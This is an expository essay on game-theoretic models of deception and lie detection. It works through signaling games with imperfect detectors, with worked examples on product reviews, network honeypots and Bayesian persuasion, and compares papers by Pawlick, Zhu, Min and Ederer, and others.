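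Pawlick and colleagues prove that the receiver's expected payoff stays the same even if the sender makes mistakes, and they take this as a sign that the receiver's strategy is robust. The strategy protects him when the sender's behavior changes, but it also stops him from benefiting. If every reviewer became honest, a shopper who kept to this strategy would still be wrong a quarter of the time, when believing the reviews would have made him right every time.

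The aggressive detector helps the shopper because reviewers expect shoppers to respond to its alarms. Given how reviewers behave in equilibrium, a single shopper could ignore the detector and believe every review without doing any worse. He already believes reviews when there is no alarm, and after an alarm he is indifferent between believing the review and not. But if all shoppers ignored the detector, reviewers would have no reason to keep praising good headphones more often than bad ones.

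### Quality and aggressiveness

Pawlick and colleagues describe a detector by its quality, J = β − α, which statisticians call Youden's J, and its aggressiveness, G = β + α − 1. G is positive for aggressive detectors, negative for conservative ones and zero when the two error rates are equal. J can't exceed 1 − |G|, so a high-quality detector can't be very aggressive or very conservative.

The shopper's accuracy in the middle range follows from his mix. With an aggressive detector he is right with probability β/(α + β). With a conservative one, the same reasoning applied to silence gives (1 − α)/(2 − α − β). Written in terms of J and G, both become

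accuracy = ½[1 + J/(1 + |G|)]

| Lies caught (β) | Truths flagged (α) | J | G | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0 | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 0.6 | −0.2 | 75% |

Pawlick and colleagues offer two propositions about the receiver's payoff. A better detector never lowers it if the detector's aggressiveness is held fixed, and at a given detector quality the payoff is highest when the error rates are equal. They base both propositions on numerical experiments and leave the proofs for later work.

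Both results follow from the accuracy formula. Accuracy rises with J and falls with |G|, and the middle range is exactly the set of priors at which this accuracy gives the receiver a higher payoff than acting on the prior alone. His payoff is therefore the larger of what he gets from this accuracy and what he gets from acting on the prior alone, which doesn't depend on the detector.

For example, suppose the shopper values avoiding a bad pair at 15 and buying a good pair at 22. At a prior of 28%, he would average 10.8 per pair by never buying, 12.7 with the 90% and 30% detector, and 13.6 with the 80% and 20% detector. At a prior of 15%, the 90% and 30% detector doesn't help him, and the 80% and 20% detector raises his average only from 12.75 to 12.84.

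These payoffs are the same in every equilibrium. Each type of sender wants only to make the receiver wrong, so her best reply is always the one that hurts him most. As in a zero-sum game, he therefore earns the most he can guarantee himself against any sender.

Pawlick and colleagues advise whoever sets the threshold for an alarm to make the two error rates equal. Their proposition does not quite support this, because it compares detectors of the same quality, and moving the threshold usually changes J as well as G. The advice is still right, because accuracy depends only on the weaker kind of evidence. With an aggressive detector, that is an alarm, whose likelihood ratio is β/α. With a conservative one, it is silence, whose likelihood ratio is (1 − α)/(1 − β). If the detector flags the most suspicious reviews first, lowering the threshold makes alarms weaker evidence and silence stronger.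 The weaker of the two is therefore as strong as possible when they are equal, which happens when the error rates are equal.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and flags 20% of truths, and lowering its threshold raises those rates to 95% and 30%. Its quality rises from 0.60 to 0.65, but the shopper's accuracy in the middle range falls from 80% to 76%. The extra false alarms give truthful reviewers a better chance of fooling him, so he has to overlook more alarms.

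When a test screens things that don't react to it, such as machine parts, the best threshold depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is. In the signaling game, the corresponding quantities determine whether the market is in the middle range, but they don't affect which threshold is best within it.

### Which detectors make messages true

Pawlick and colleagues also study the share of the sender's messages that are true, which they call the truth-induction rate. Their theorem covers the heavy and middle ranges and assumes that the receiver's two stakes are equal. Under these conditions, the rate is at least one half with an aggressive detector and at most one half with a conservative one.

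In the heavy ranges this follows from the truth-telling and falsification conventions. In the middle range, the share of true messages is

- β/(α + β) for an aggressive detector
- (1 − β)/(2 − α − β) for a conservative detector

The share of true reviews is 75% with the aggressive detector (90% and 30%) and 25% with the conservative one (70% and 10%). With the aggressive detector, the shopper loses nothing by believing every review, so his accuracy equals the share of true reviews. With the conservative detector, he loses nothing by disbelieving every review, so his accuracy equals the share of lies, which is also 75%.

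The theorem depends on equal stakes. With stakes of 15 and 22, the share of true messages under the aggressive detector falls from 81% at the bottom of the middle range to 67% at the top. It stays at 75% throughout only if each review is weighted by what the shopper has at stake. Very unequal stakes can push the share below half, as they can in the heavy ranges.

Holm had earlier found that the sender lies more often when the receiver is better at detecting lies, which seems to point the other way. In his game the receiver sometimes gets proof of a lie and never gets a false alarm, so the detector is conservative, with α equal to zero. The share of lies is 1/(2 − β). If the receiver catches half of all lies, two-thirds of statements are false, and if he catches 80%, five-sixths are. Holm explains that when lies are easy to detect, the absence of a signal makes a statement more credible. The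 receiver then believes such statements more often, so telling the truth is less likely to fool him.

The two results are consistent if the false-positive rate stays fixed while detection improves. The following figures assume equal stakes, a middle-range prior and a detector that flags 20% of true messages.

| Lies caught (β) | True messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | 27% | 73% |
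| 80% | 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 100% | 83% | 83% |

At first, catching more lies leads to more lying, as in Holm's game. Once the detector becomes aggressive, most messages are true, and the share of true messages rises slightly as it catches more lies. The shopper gains at every step. He is still wrong 17% of the time even when the detector catches every lie, because reviewers can tell the truth and hope for a false alarm.

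Holm also ran his bluffing game as a face-to-face experiment, and the players told the truth more often than standard theory predicts. This fitted one of his hypotheses about detection, but other observations did not, so the experiment only partly supports the theory. More altruistic players were worse at bluffing, which suggests that some people may not treat even a game of pure conflict as purely competitive.

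### Honest wording and information

Aggressive detectors make communication more literal, but not necessarily more informative. At a prior of 28%, a shopper learns as much from reviews in the market with the conservative detector, where 79% of them are false, as in the market with the aggressive one, where 79% are true.

Under the conservative detector, reviewers praise 91% of bad headphones and 53% of good ones, so praise lowers the chance that the headphones are good to 18.5%, and a pan raises it to 67.2%. These are the same two beliefs as before, and each occurs as often as before, but the message that leads to each has switched. The two games are the same except for their labels. If praise and pans swap names, every lie becomes a truth. If alarms and silence also swap names, a detector that caught 90% of lies and flagged 30% of truths becomes one that catches 70% and flags 10%.

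Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, makes the same point about ordinary cheap talk. If we take any equilibrium, relabel the messages and have the receiver reinterpret them to match, we get another equilibrium with the same outcome. A detector restricts this freedom because its alarms depend on what the messages are supposed to mean. If only the messages were relabeled, the detector would raise alarms for the wrong ones.

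Sobel also separates lying from deception. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another message would have. If we judge deception by the shopper's beliefs before he checks the detector, the deceptive messages under the aggressive detector are the lies. Under the conservative detector, a reviewer who truthfully pans bad headphones raises the shopper's belief that they are good to 67.2%, while praise would have lowered it to 18.5%. This makes the truthful review, rather than the lie, the deceptive one. In both markets, 21% of reviews are deceptive.

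The wording of reviews still matters to anyone who takes it literally. With equal stakes, a newcomer who believed every review would be right 75% of the time under the aggressive detector and 25% under the conservative one. A website that ranks products by their average rating also takes reviews literally. A shopper who knows the local convention for reading reviews gains nothing from a switch to the aggressive detector. Pawlick and colleagues recommend aggressive detectors where truthful communication is a goal in itself, and the presence of literal readers is a good reason to adopt that goal.

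### The jump at equal error rates

The best detector for the receiver has G = 0, which is exactly where the convention flips. Pawlick and colleagues find that as G passes through zero, with quality held fixed, the sender's probabilities of praise switch to their complements. Two detectors that would be hard to tell apart by watching them work can therefore have very different effects. When stakes are equal, a detector that catches 81% of lies and flags 21% of truths makes 79% of messages true, while one that catches 79% of lies and flags 19% of truths makes only 21% of them true.

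The jump barely affects the shopper's payoff. His accuracy is 79% on both sides of it, and his rule hardly changes. With the first detector he ignores about 2% of alarms, and with the second he distrusts about 2% of the reviews that pass without one. But the way he should read a review before he looks at the detector changes abruptly.

When the error rates are exactly equal, he simply believes reviews that pass and disbelieves those that don't. Since reviewers are then indifferent, any mix will do if it leaves him willing to follow that rule. For the 80% and 20% detector and equal stakes, anything from 20% to 80% of messages may be true, and the pooling equilibria mentioned earlier are among the possibilities. (As printed, the truth-induction theorem includes G = 0 in both of its halves, which would force the share to be exactly half. It should leave that case out.)

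Someone who chooses a detector can avoid this uncertainty with little loss of accuracy. Moving from 80% and 20% to 81% and 21% lowers the shopper's accuracy by about half a percentage point, and in equilibrium most reviews are then true. But reviewers have to know which way the detector leans. If they think it is slightly conservative when it is slightly aggressive, they will follow the opposite convention, and a shopper who assumes their reviews are mostly true will misread them.

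## Honeypots: when the deceiver gains from being detectable

A honeypot is a decoy computer on a network. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any activity there suggests a break-in, and the network's owner can watch what the intruder does. In Pawlick and Zhu's 2015 model, the defender of a network can do better when attackers have an imperfect way of spotting her deception, even though a honeypot works by passing for a real machine.

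The defender is the sender in this game and the attacker is the receiver. Each system on the network is either real or a honeypot, and both players know the proportions. The defender presents each system as one or the other, truthfully or not. The attacker sees how a system looks, may get an alarm if the defender has disguised it, and then attacks or withdraws.

Defenders can disguise honeypots as real systems and real systems as honeypots. *Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) notes that sophisticated attackers tend to avoid machines they suspect of being honeypots, so planting signs of a honeypot on a real machine can steer them away from it. In the 2018 version of the model, the message is how busy a system looks. Real systems are usually busy and honeypots are usually idle, but the defender can simulate activity on a honeypot or reduce it on a real system. An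 alarm means the attacker has noticed something artificial.

The payoffs are as follows.

| System | Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | attacks | −10 | 15 |
| Real | withdraws | 1 | 0 |
| Honeypot | attacks | 5 | −22 |
| Honeypot | withdraws | 0 | 0 |

Pawlick and Zhu took these numbers from a honeypot game by Carroll and Grosu, in which the attacker could pay to test a system before deciding. Pawlick and Zhu replaced the paid test with a detector that is sometimes wrong.

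### What happens without detection

As in the headphone market, a receiver without a detector relies only on the prior. If a share s of systems is real, attacking all of them earns him 15s − 22(1 − s) per system, which is positive when s is above 22/37, or about 59.5%.

The defender's average payoff per system falls sharply at that point, from about 0.6 just below it, where the attacker leaves every system alone, to about −3.9 just above it, where he attacks them all. The attacker's own payoff there is nearly the same either way, so Pawlick and Zhu warn that an attacker who wanted to hurt the defender could do so while losing almost nothing himself.

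### What an imperfect detector changes

Now suppose that the attacker's detector catches 80% of disguises but also gives a false alarm for 50% of the systems that the defender presents truthfully. Even this poor detector creates a middle range, in which about 48% to 70% of systems are real. In this range, the attacker makes the right choice 0.8/1.3 = 61.5% of the time for both kinds of system.

Pawlick and Zhu find that the defender gains from this detector when roughly 60% to 70% of systems are real. When half are real, the detector lowers her average payoff from 0.5 to about −2, because an attacker who would have stayed away now attacks some systems.

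To see where the gain comes from, take a network of 65 real systems and 35 honeypots. Without detection, the attacker attacks all 100. With the detector, he makes two kinds of change:

- He withdraws from 25 of the real systems by mistake. Each of these saves the defender 11 points, the difference between −10 and 1, and costs him 15.
- He correctly withdraws from about 21.5 of the honeypots. Each of these costs the defender 5 points and saves him 22.

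The defender gains 275 points and loses about 108, so her average per system rises from −4.75 to about −3.08. The attacker gives up 375 points but avoids losing about 474, so his average rises from 2.05 to about 3.04.

Both players can gain because they weigh real systems and honeypots differently. The attacker's choice matters more than twice as much to the defender at a real system as at a honeypot (11 against 5), while it matters more to the attacker at a honeypot (22 against 15). If the ratio of these stakes were the same for both players, the game would be equivalent to a zero-sum one, and anything that helped the attacker would hurt the defender.

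Pawlick and colleagues describe the attacker without a good detector as "reckless". He attacks everything because honeypots are too rare to deter him and he can't tell them from real systems. A detector gives him a reason to hold back, and some of the systems he then leaves alone are real.

### Why better detection still hurts her

The defender gains when a detector moves the attacker out of the range where he attacks everything. Once he is in the middle range, further improvements only hurt her. If he is right with probability a, her average payoff there is

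5 − 4s − a(5 + 6s)

which falls as a rises. The following table gives her average payoff for four networks and four levels of detection. The first percentage for each imperfect detector is the share of disguises it catches, and the second is its false-alarm rate.

| Real systems | No detection | 80% and 50% | 90% and 30% | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | −2.15 | −4.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.92 | −3.00 | −5.00 |
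| 65% | −4.75 | −3.08 | −4.28 | −6.50 |
| 80% | −7.00 | −7.00 | −5.55 | −8.00 |

When 65% of the systems are real, the defender prefers the weaker of the two imperfect detectors. When 80% are real, she prefers the stronger one, and the weaker one makes no difference because the attacker ignores it and attacks everything. Perfect detection gives her the worst result in every row. The attacker then hits every real system and avoids every honeypot, so the honeypots neither deter nor catch him.

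For the network with 65% real systems, detection helps the defender when the attacker's detector is right between about 56% and 80% of the time. Below 56%, the attacker ignores the detector, and above 80%, he finds too many of the real systems.

Pawlick and colleagues (2018) show more generally that a better detector, with its aggressiveness held fixed, does not necessarily lower the sender's payoff. They prove this with a numerical example that compares three detectors. The defender does best against the worst detector when 40% of systems are honeypots, but against the best one when 10% are. The difference follows from the formula for the middle range. With 40% honeypots, the attacker is so close to indifferent that almost any detector changes what he does, and every improvement after that lowers her payoff. With 10%, he attacks everything unless he can be right at least 86% of the time.

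### A defender who can choose the mix

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders who use deception should not always try to eliminate leaks, because signs of deception can deter attackers. This is reasonable advice for a defender who has too few honeypots and can't add more. If she can add more, doing so is the better option.

With 65 real systems and no detection, 45 honeypots are enough to make the attacker withdraw from every system. A defender who has 35 could therefore add ten and raise her average from −4.75 to about 0.6, much more than the detector gives her. She would need 71 honeypots for complete deterrence against the weaker detector and 133 against the stronger one. So a defender who can cheaply add honeypots would rather face an attacker who can't detect them, and being detectable helps only in networks where honeypots are scarce.

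The model does not explain why honeypots would be scarce, because it treats both honeypots and disguises as free. Pawlick and colleagues defend the assumption that disguises are free by arguing that a defender can write a program once and reuse it. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) adds costs for maintaining each honeypot and for making one look lively. With such costs, a defender may reasonably stop short of complete deterrence.

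She could also gain by committing to a rule for disguising systems. In the equilibrium with 65% real systems and the weaker detector, she disguises about two-thirds of the honeypots and one-sixth of the real systems. If she could instead bind herself to disguise every honeypot and no real system, and the attacker knew it, he would withdraw whenever the alarm sounded, which would spare half of the real systems. Her average payoff would rise from −3.08 to −2.58, and his from 3.04 to 3.34. Without commitment, this rule would not be an equilibrium, because it is a form of pooling, which fails in the middle range. She would stop disguising honeypots, because false alarms would draw attacks to half of any undisguised ones, while only 20% of disguised ones would be attacked.

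### Extensions

Later models in network security relax the assumptions of two types, one round and one receiver.

Zhang and colleagues add evidence to the game described earlier, in which the type is a number and lying lowers the sender's payoff. The receiver needs the evidence only for the high types, who all report the top of the scale. He divides these types into two groups and investigates which group the sender belongs to, with some chance of error. High types may also split into several pools by wording the same report differently, which tells the receiver roughly where they are on the scale. They find that when the conflict of interest is small, this partial disclosure need not lower the sender's total payoff. This is a milder version of the honeypot result, since a deceiver again has no reason to hide everything.

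Their multistage model reverses the roles, so the sender is a network user who may be an attacker and the receiver is the defender. The user's type is a number measuring how much damage she could do. There is no separate detector, so the defender learns from what the user does at each stage. In a simulated four-stage attack on a chemical plant, a suspicious defender protects the system so often that no type of user attacks. As the defender comes to trust the user, he protects the system less, and users who pose a smaller threat begin to attack as well. An attacker must therefore weigh an immediate gain against the benefit of looking harmless until a better opportunity comes.

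*Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) models one sender who faces an unknown number of receivers. The sender tries to take over many internet-connected devices, such as heating controllers, by logging in to them. Some devices can't recognize a suspicious login, some recognize it and lock the sender out, and some can also take action against the sender, for example by reporting the attempt to an internet provider.

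In this model, as the law requires more devices to have detectors, attacks fall by a fixed amount and then stop falling. Attackers persist just often enough that locking out a suspicious login, which might come from the device's owner, is no better or worse for the device than allowing it. That rate of attack depends on the device's stakes and the detector's error rates, but not on how many devices have detectors. As detectors become more common, each device that has one locks out suspicious logins less often.

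Rewarding devices for fighting back works better, because it leads them to act on weaker suspicion. Pawlick and Zhu find that a large enough reward can push the rate of attack as low as the designer wants, if the response hurts attackers enough to deter them. If it doesn't, they attack as often as before.

### How far the evidence goes

The honeypot result is a possibility result. Pawlick and Zhu assumed the payoffs rather than measuring them, and no field data test the model.

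The defender can gain from being detectable under a wide range of payoffs. With 65% real systems and the weaker detector, she gains unless she values an attack on a honeypot at least 1.16 times as much as a spared real system. She might if she ran the honeypots mainly to study attackers, but most owners probably care more about their real machines.

The attacker's payoffs matter more. If he lost 5 instead of 22 by attacking a honeypot, then without a detector he would attack everything once more than 25% of systems were real. The weaker detector would change what he does only when the real share was between about 17% and 35%. At 65%, he would ignore it and the defender would gain nothing. An attacker who can discard a failed attempt and start again elsewhere may well lose this little.

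The model also assumes that both sides know the detection rates, which is doubtful. Pawlick and colleagues find numerically that the defender almost always earns more when the attacker departs from his best strategy. The defender's own mistakes are more worrying, because a leak that helps her against a weak detector may hurt her against a strong one.

According to the 2021 survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, most research on deception games relies on simulation, although Cranford and colleagues have had people play a signaling game against a defender who sends deceptive signals.

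*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest relevant experiment. It analyzes the work of 123 professional red teamers, who test organizations' security by attacking it. Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. The experimenters warned some participants in each group that there might be deception. Those who had both decoys and a warning changed their behavior the most, compared with those who had neither.

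This supports the broader idea that a defender need not keep her use of decoys secret, but it doesn't test whether she gains when attackers can identify them. Attackers who are warned that decoys may exist change their prior, while attackers with a detector get evidence about a particular machine. The incentives also differed, because attacks on decoys simply failed and the participants had a job to do, so they could not walk away. With equal numbers of real machines and decoys, an attacker who had the payoffs in Pawlick and Zhu's model and no detector would not have attacked.

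*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) comes closer to varying detectability. It compares honeypots left in their default state, disguised honeypots, and networks in which both the honeypots and the real machines are disguised. A preliminary analysis suggests that participants could recognize the default honeypots, but the study had too few participants to settle some of the comparisons.

In practice, 90% of organizations prefer not to advertise that they use deception, according to a pilot by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The same article mentions evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company runs honeypots.

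A direct test of Pawlick and Zhu's result would fix the number of honeypots, penalize attackers for attacking them, and vary how easily attackers could recognize them. In a network where attackers would attack everything if they couldn't recognize honeypots, the model predicts that the defender's losses would first fall and then rise as recognition improved.

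## A persuader who lies more as detection improves

The defender of the honeypot network would have gained by committing to a rule for disguising her machines. Min and Ederer study a sender who can make such a commitment and who wants the receiver to take the same action regardless of the sender's type. As lie detection improves, the sender lies more, and up to a point the receiver gains nothing from the improvement.

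### Persuasion with commitment

Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion. The standard model comes from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The sender commits to a messaging rule before she learns her type, and the receiver knows the rule.

Suppose a seller labels each pair of headphones "good" or "bad". A third of her stock is good, and the shopper buys a pair if it is at least 50% likely to be good. If she labeled truthfully, she would sell a third of her stock. If she called everything good, he would ignore the labels and buy nothing. Her best rule is to label all the good pairs and half of the bad ones "good". Out of 300 pairs, 200 then carry the label "good", and 100 of those are good, so the shopper is just willing to buy them. She sells two-thirds of her stock, and he does no better than if he had bought nothing.

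The seller needs commitment because she would like to call every bad pair good once the shopper acts on her labels. An outside auditor or her own reputation might hold her to a published grading standard. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) offers a foundation for commitment when a patient sender faces a series of receivers who don't know how much she minds lying.

### How the seller cancels out a weak detector

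The game now includes a detector that flags each false label with probability q and never flags a true one. In the earlier notation, β is q and α is zero. A flagged "good" label proves that the pair is bad.

Let μ be the prior for good headphones and t the probability at which the shopper is willing to buy, with t above μ. If the seller calls all the good pairs good and a share x of the bad ones, a "good" label without an alarm persuades him as long as

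μ / [μ + (1 − μ)(1 − q)x] ≥ t

The largest share of bad pairs that she can mislabel is then

x = μ(1 − t) / [t(1 − μ)(1 − q)]

With μ = 1/3 and t = 1/2, this comes to 0.5/(1 − q). She mislabels half of the bad pairs when there is no detector, two-thirds when it catches 25% of lies, and all of them when it catches 50%. She can't go any further, so the formula stops working at

q̄ = 1 − μ(1 − t)/[t(1 − μ)]

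which is 50% here.

Up to that point, the extra lies exactly offset the better detection. When the detector catches a quarter of lies, she mislabels 133 of the 200 bad pairs and it flags 33 of those. When it catches half, she mislabels all 200 and it flags 100. Either way, 100 bad pairs get through, she sells 200 pairs, and the shopper only breaks even. At q̄ every pair carries the same label, so the shopper learns nothing from the labels and relies entirely on the detector.

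The value of q̄ depends on how hard the shopper is to persuade. If only 10% of the stock were good, a detector would have to catch more than 89% of lies to help him. If 45% were good, it would have to catch more than 18%. Min and Ederer point out that a receiver who had to pay for better detection would do so only if it raised q above q̄.

### Why she calls good headphones bad

Suppose the detector catches 80% of lies. If the seller went on calling every pair good, she would sell all the good pairs and the 20% of bad ones that the detector missed, or 47% of her stock. She can raise this to 50% by calling most of her good headphones bad. Out of 960 pairs, 320 are good, and her best rule gives these results:

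| Headphones | Label | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "good" | 120 | 0 |
| Good | "bad" | 40 | 160 |
| Bad | "good" | 120 | 480 |
| Bad | "bad" | 40 | 0 |

The shopper refuses only the 480 pairs labeled "good" that set off an alarm. An alarm on a "bad" label proves the pair is good, so he buys all 160 of those. Without an alarm, the odds are even under both labels, and he buys.

A "bad" label without an alarm can still be persuasive because most pairs labeled "bad" are good. Of the 240 pairs with that label, 200 are good, so the label alone raises the chance that a pair is good to 83%. The detector would probably have caught a false label, so its silence cuts the odds that the pair is good by a factor of five, from 5 to 1 to even.

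The seller loses nothing by mislabeling good headphones, since the buyer buys them whether or not the alarm sounds. This lets her put a truthful "bad" label on 40 of the bad pairs, which always sell because the detector never flags a true label.

This works only above q̄. With a weaker detector, so many bad pairs escape that he can't be 50% confident in everything that passes without an alarm. For detectors above q̄, the optimal rule is

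P("good" | good) = (1 − q)[1/(1 − q̄) − (1 − q)]/[q(2 − q)]

P("bad" | bad) = (1 − q)(q − q̄)/[q(2 − q)]

The table below gives results for the same market. The shopper is right if he buys a good pair or refuses a bad one.

| Lies caught | Good pairs called "good" | Bad pairs called "good" | Pairs sold | Shopper is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
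| 50% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 38% | 94% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 19% | 96% | 42% | 91% |

When q is above q̄, better detection helps the shopper and hurts the seller, even though most labels are now false. As q approaches one, the seller mislabels almost everything. This behavior resembles the falsification convention under conservative detectors.

### When the commitment may not hold

Min and Ederer also consider a seller whose commitment binds only with probability κ. Otherwise she chooses the label freely after seeing the pair. The shopper can't tell whether the commitment was binding. Min and Ederer assume that the players reach the seller's favorite equilibrium.

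She can still cancel out a weak detector if her commitment κ is at least (q̄ − q)/(1 − q). In the example, this minimum is 50% without a detector, 33% when the detector catches a quarter of lies, and zero when q reaches q̄. A better detector lowers the minimum because it catches more of the lies she tells when she is free to choose, which makes her "good" label more credible.

Lying about good headphones takes much more commitment. In this example, the seller's commitment must bind at least 93% of the time, whatever the detector's quality. If she were free to choose, she would label every bad pair "bad", since that label always sells, and the shopper would soon stop buying pairs labeled "bad". Min and Ederer say their main results hold under partial commitment, but this one holds only when commitment is almost complete.

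Partial commitment can also make better detection harm the receiver. Suppose κ is one-third. If the detector catches fewer than 25% of lies, the shopper won't buy a pair with an unflagged "good" label, even if the seller's rule is complete honesty. He buys only when the detector flags a "bad" label, which proves that the pair is good. The seller therefore calls every good pair bad and hopes that the detector catches her. With detection just below 25%, she sells about 8% of her stock, and the shopper makes the right choice about 75% of the time.

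When the detector catches 25% of lies, the "good" label becomes just credible enough to sell headphones. She now sells two-thirds of her stock, and his accuracy drops to 67%. It doesn't return to 75% until the detector catches 62.5% of lies.

The drop is larger when the seller can't commit at all. His accuracy climbs to 83% as detection approaches 50% and then falls to 67%. (In their 2022 version, Min and Ederer state that the receiver always gains from better detection when there is no commitment. The formulas in the 2025 version show otherwise.)

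For any given detector, more commitment never hurts the seller or helps the shopper. In the honeypot game, by contrast, the attacker would have gained from the defender's commitment, because those two players' interests were less directly opposed.

### False alarms, vague labels and more than two types

False alarms hurt the seller without necessarily helping the shopper. Suppose a detector catches 25% of lies and flags 2% of true labels. The shopper refuses every flagged "good" pair, so the seller loses 2% of her sales. She adjusts how often she lies to keep him indifferent about buying the rest, so he again only breaks even. Min and Ederer prove that this holds for any detector below q̄ if false alarms are rare enough.

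Checking the headphones would help the shopper more than checking the labels. Suppose an inspector reveals the true quality of a random quarter of the stock. The seller's labels don't affect what the inspector finds, so she labels half of the bad pairs "good", as she would without any detection. She sells 58% of her stock, and the shopper is right 75% of the time, compared with 67% with a lie detector that catches a quarter of lies. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* reaches the opposite ranking when the sender can't commit and the receiver pays for each check, because the risk of being caught then keeps some types of sender honest.

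A seller who can be vague doesn't need to lie. She can leave the good pairs and half of the bad ones unlabeled, and truthfully label the rest "bad". The shopper buys the unlabeled pairs. Because the seller never lies, she sells two-thirds of her stock however accurate the detector is.

With three or more types, detection loses its effect on payoffs even if every label must name one exact quality. Min and Ederer's 2022 version works through a three-type case. To put numbers on it, suppose a stock of 100 pairs contains 10 excellent ones worth 1, 20 decent ones worth 0.75 and 70 poor ones worth nothing. The shopper buys if the expected value is at least 0.5. The seller labels them like this:

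- She calls the 20 decent pairs "excellent", along with 10 poor ones.
- She calls the 10 excellent pairs "decent", along with another 10 poor ones.
- She truthfully calls the other 50 poor pairs "poor".

Pairs labeled "excellent" or "decent" are worth 0.5 on average, so he buys all 50 of them. She couldn't sell more even if he had no detector. Every one of these labels is a lie, so he learns nothing from an alarm. Even a perfect detector would only confirm that an "excellent" pair is not excellent, and he still wouldn't know whether it is decent or poor.

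This result depends on the detector catching all lies equally often. If it caught big lies more often than small ones, an alarm on a "decent" label would suggest a poor pair rather than an excellent one. The shopper must also understand that a pair labeled "decent" is never decent.

The seller is less secure when the shopper can choose among more responses, such as buying one pair or three. Min and Ederer find that a weak detector then leaves her payoff unchanged only when the shopper's prior is low enough or high enough. For priors in between, any detection lowers it.

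A high prior also produces a strange rule, in which the seller labels all her stock bad. Suppose 60% of headphones are good and the shopper buys whenever the chance of a good pair is at least 50%. He would buy every pair if the seller could leave them unlabeled. If she must label them and calls them all good, alarms will expose some of the bad pairs. If she calls them all bad, an alarm can only reveal a good pair, and he still buys everything as long as the detector catches no more than a third of lies.

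### Why Dziuda and Salas find less lying

In the cheap-talk model of Dziuda and Salas (2018), by contrast, better detection leads to more truth-telling. As *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* describes the model, the sender's type is a number, she wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible, and he detects each lie with a fixed probability. In equilibrium, low types claim to be high types, while moderate and high types tell the truth.

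For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the buyer pays what he expects the headphones to be worth. If the detector catches half of lies, sellers with quality below 40 claim to have quality above 60. The buyer pays 60 for any claim above 60 that passes. If the alarm sounds, he pays 20, the average quality of the liars, so a lie brings in 40 on average.

A seller whose headphones are worth 45 does better by telling the truth, and the buyer believes her because no liar claims 45. If the detector catches 80% of lies, a lie brings in 25 on average, so only sellers whose headphones are worth less than 25 lie.

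Min and Ederer name commitment as the largest difference between the two models, but it can't be the whole explanation. In their own model, a seller with no commitment who faces a detector above q̄ calls every pair good, so she lies about all of her bad headphones even if the detector improves further.

How the buyer responds matters too. Min and Ederer's shopper either buys or walks away, so a seller of bad headphones earns nothing if she tells the truth or if the detector catches her, and she has no reason not to lie. In the other model, a seller of middling headphones can get a middling price by being honest, and she risks losing part of it if she lies.

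Having many types doesn't reduce lying by itself either, since the detector had no effect on payoffs in the three-type example. The deterrent effect seems to require both middling types and a price that varies with the buyer's beliefs. It also requires a seller who can't commit. If the buyer pays the expected value, the average price equals the average quality under any labeling rule, so a seller who chose her rule in advance would gain nothing by lying. Min and Ederer vary commitment, the number of types and the number of actions separately, but not all together.

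Min and Ederer note that their assumptions can also violate one of Dziuda and Salas's two restrictions on off-path beliefs, so neither model is a special case of the other.

Evidence from politics doesn't settle which pattern is more common. Min and Ederer point out that President Trump made false claims more often as fact-checkers scrutinized him more, and they cite a study in which fact-checks barely affected how people rated candidates or voted. But many other things changed during his presidency, and it is unclear what would have committed him to a messaging rule. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* cites two studies which found that fact-checking reduced lying by politicians. This may be because getting caught harms politicians in ways that don't depend on what voters learn about the issue.

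### When being caught is costly

In Min and Ederer's model, being caught lying hurts the seller only by losing her the sale. They acknowledge that a direct penalty for lying would largely work against their result.

Suppose each alarm costs her as much as losing F sales, perhaps through a fine. If she labels a bad pair "good", she makes a sale with probability 1 − q and pays the penalty with probability q. Lying is worthwhile only if F is less than (1 − q)/q.

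In the original market, a penalty worth two sales makes no difference until detection reaches 33%. Up to that point, the share of bad pairs that she mislabels still rises from 50% to 75%. Beyond it, lying is no longer profitable, so she labels every pair truthfully and the shopper always judges correctly. Without the penalty, a detector that caught 40% of lies would be useless to him.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes the kind of game described earlier in which the sender can't commit and bigger lies cost her more. The cost may come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Such an audit happens after the receiver has acted, so it can deter lies but can't inform him. Min and Ederer's model instead has a detector that informs the receiver, and the sender faces no penalty if it catches her lying.

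In Kartik's model, nearly all types of sender exaggerate. The receiver allows for this, so he would take a sender who told the truth for a lower type than she is. Stock analysts may face the same problem when their bank does business with the company they rate, since investors who expect inflated ratings would read an honest one as bad news.

As senders lose more by lying, their claims move closer to the truth and the receiver learns more. When they lose very little by lying, many types crowd together at the top of the scale with greatly exaggerated claims, and some crowding remains however large the loss.

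### Penalizing lies or penalizing deception

If we apply Sobel's definition of deception to the shopper's beliefs before he checks the detector, all 160 true labels in Min and Ederer's market with 80% detection are deceptive, and none of the 800 false ones is. The case for penalizing lies assumes that true statements inform the receiver better than false ones, and that assumption fails in this market.

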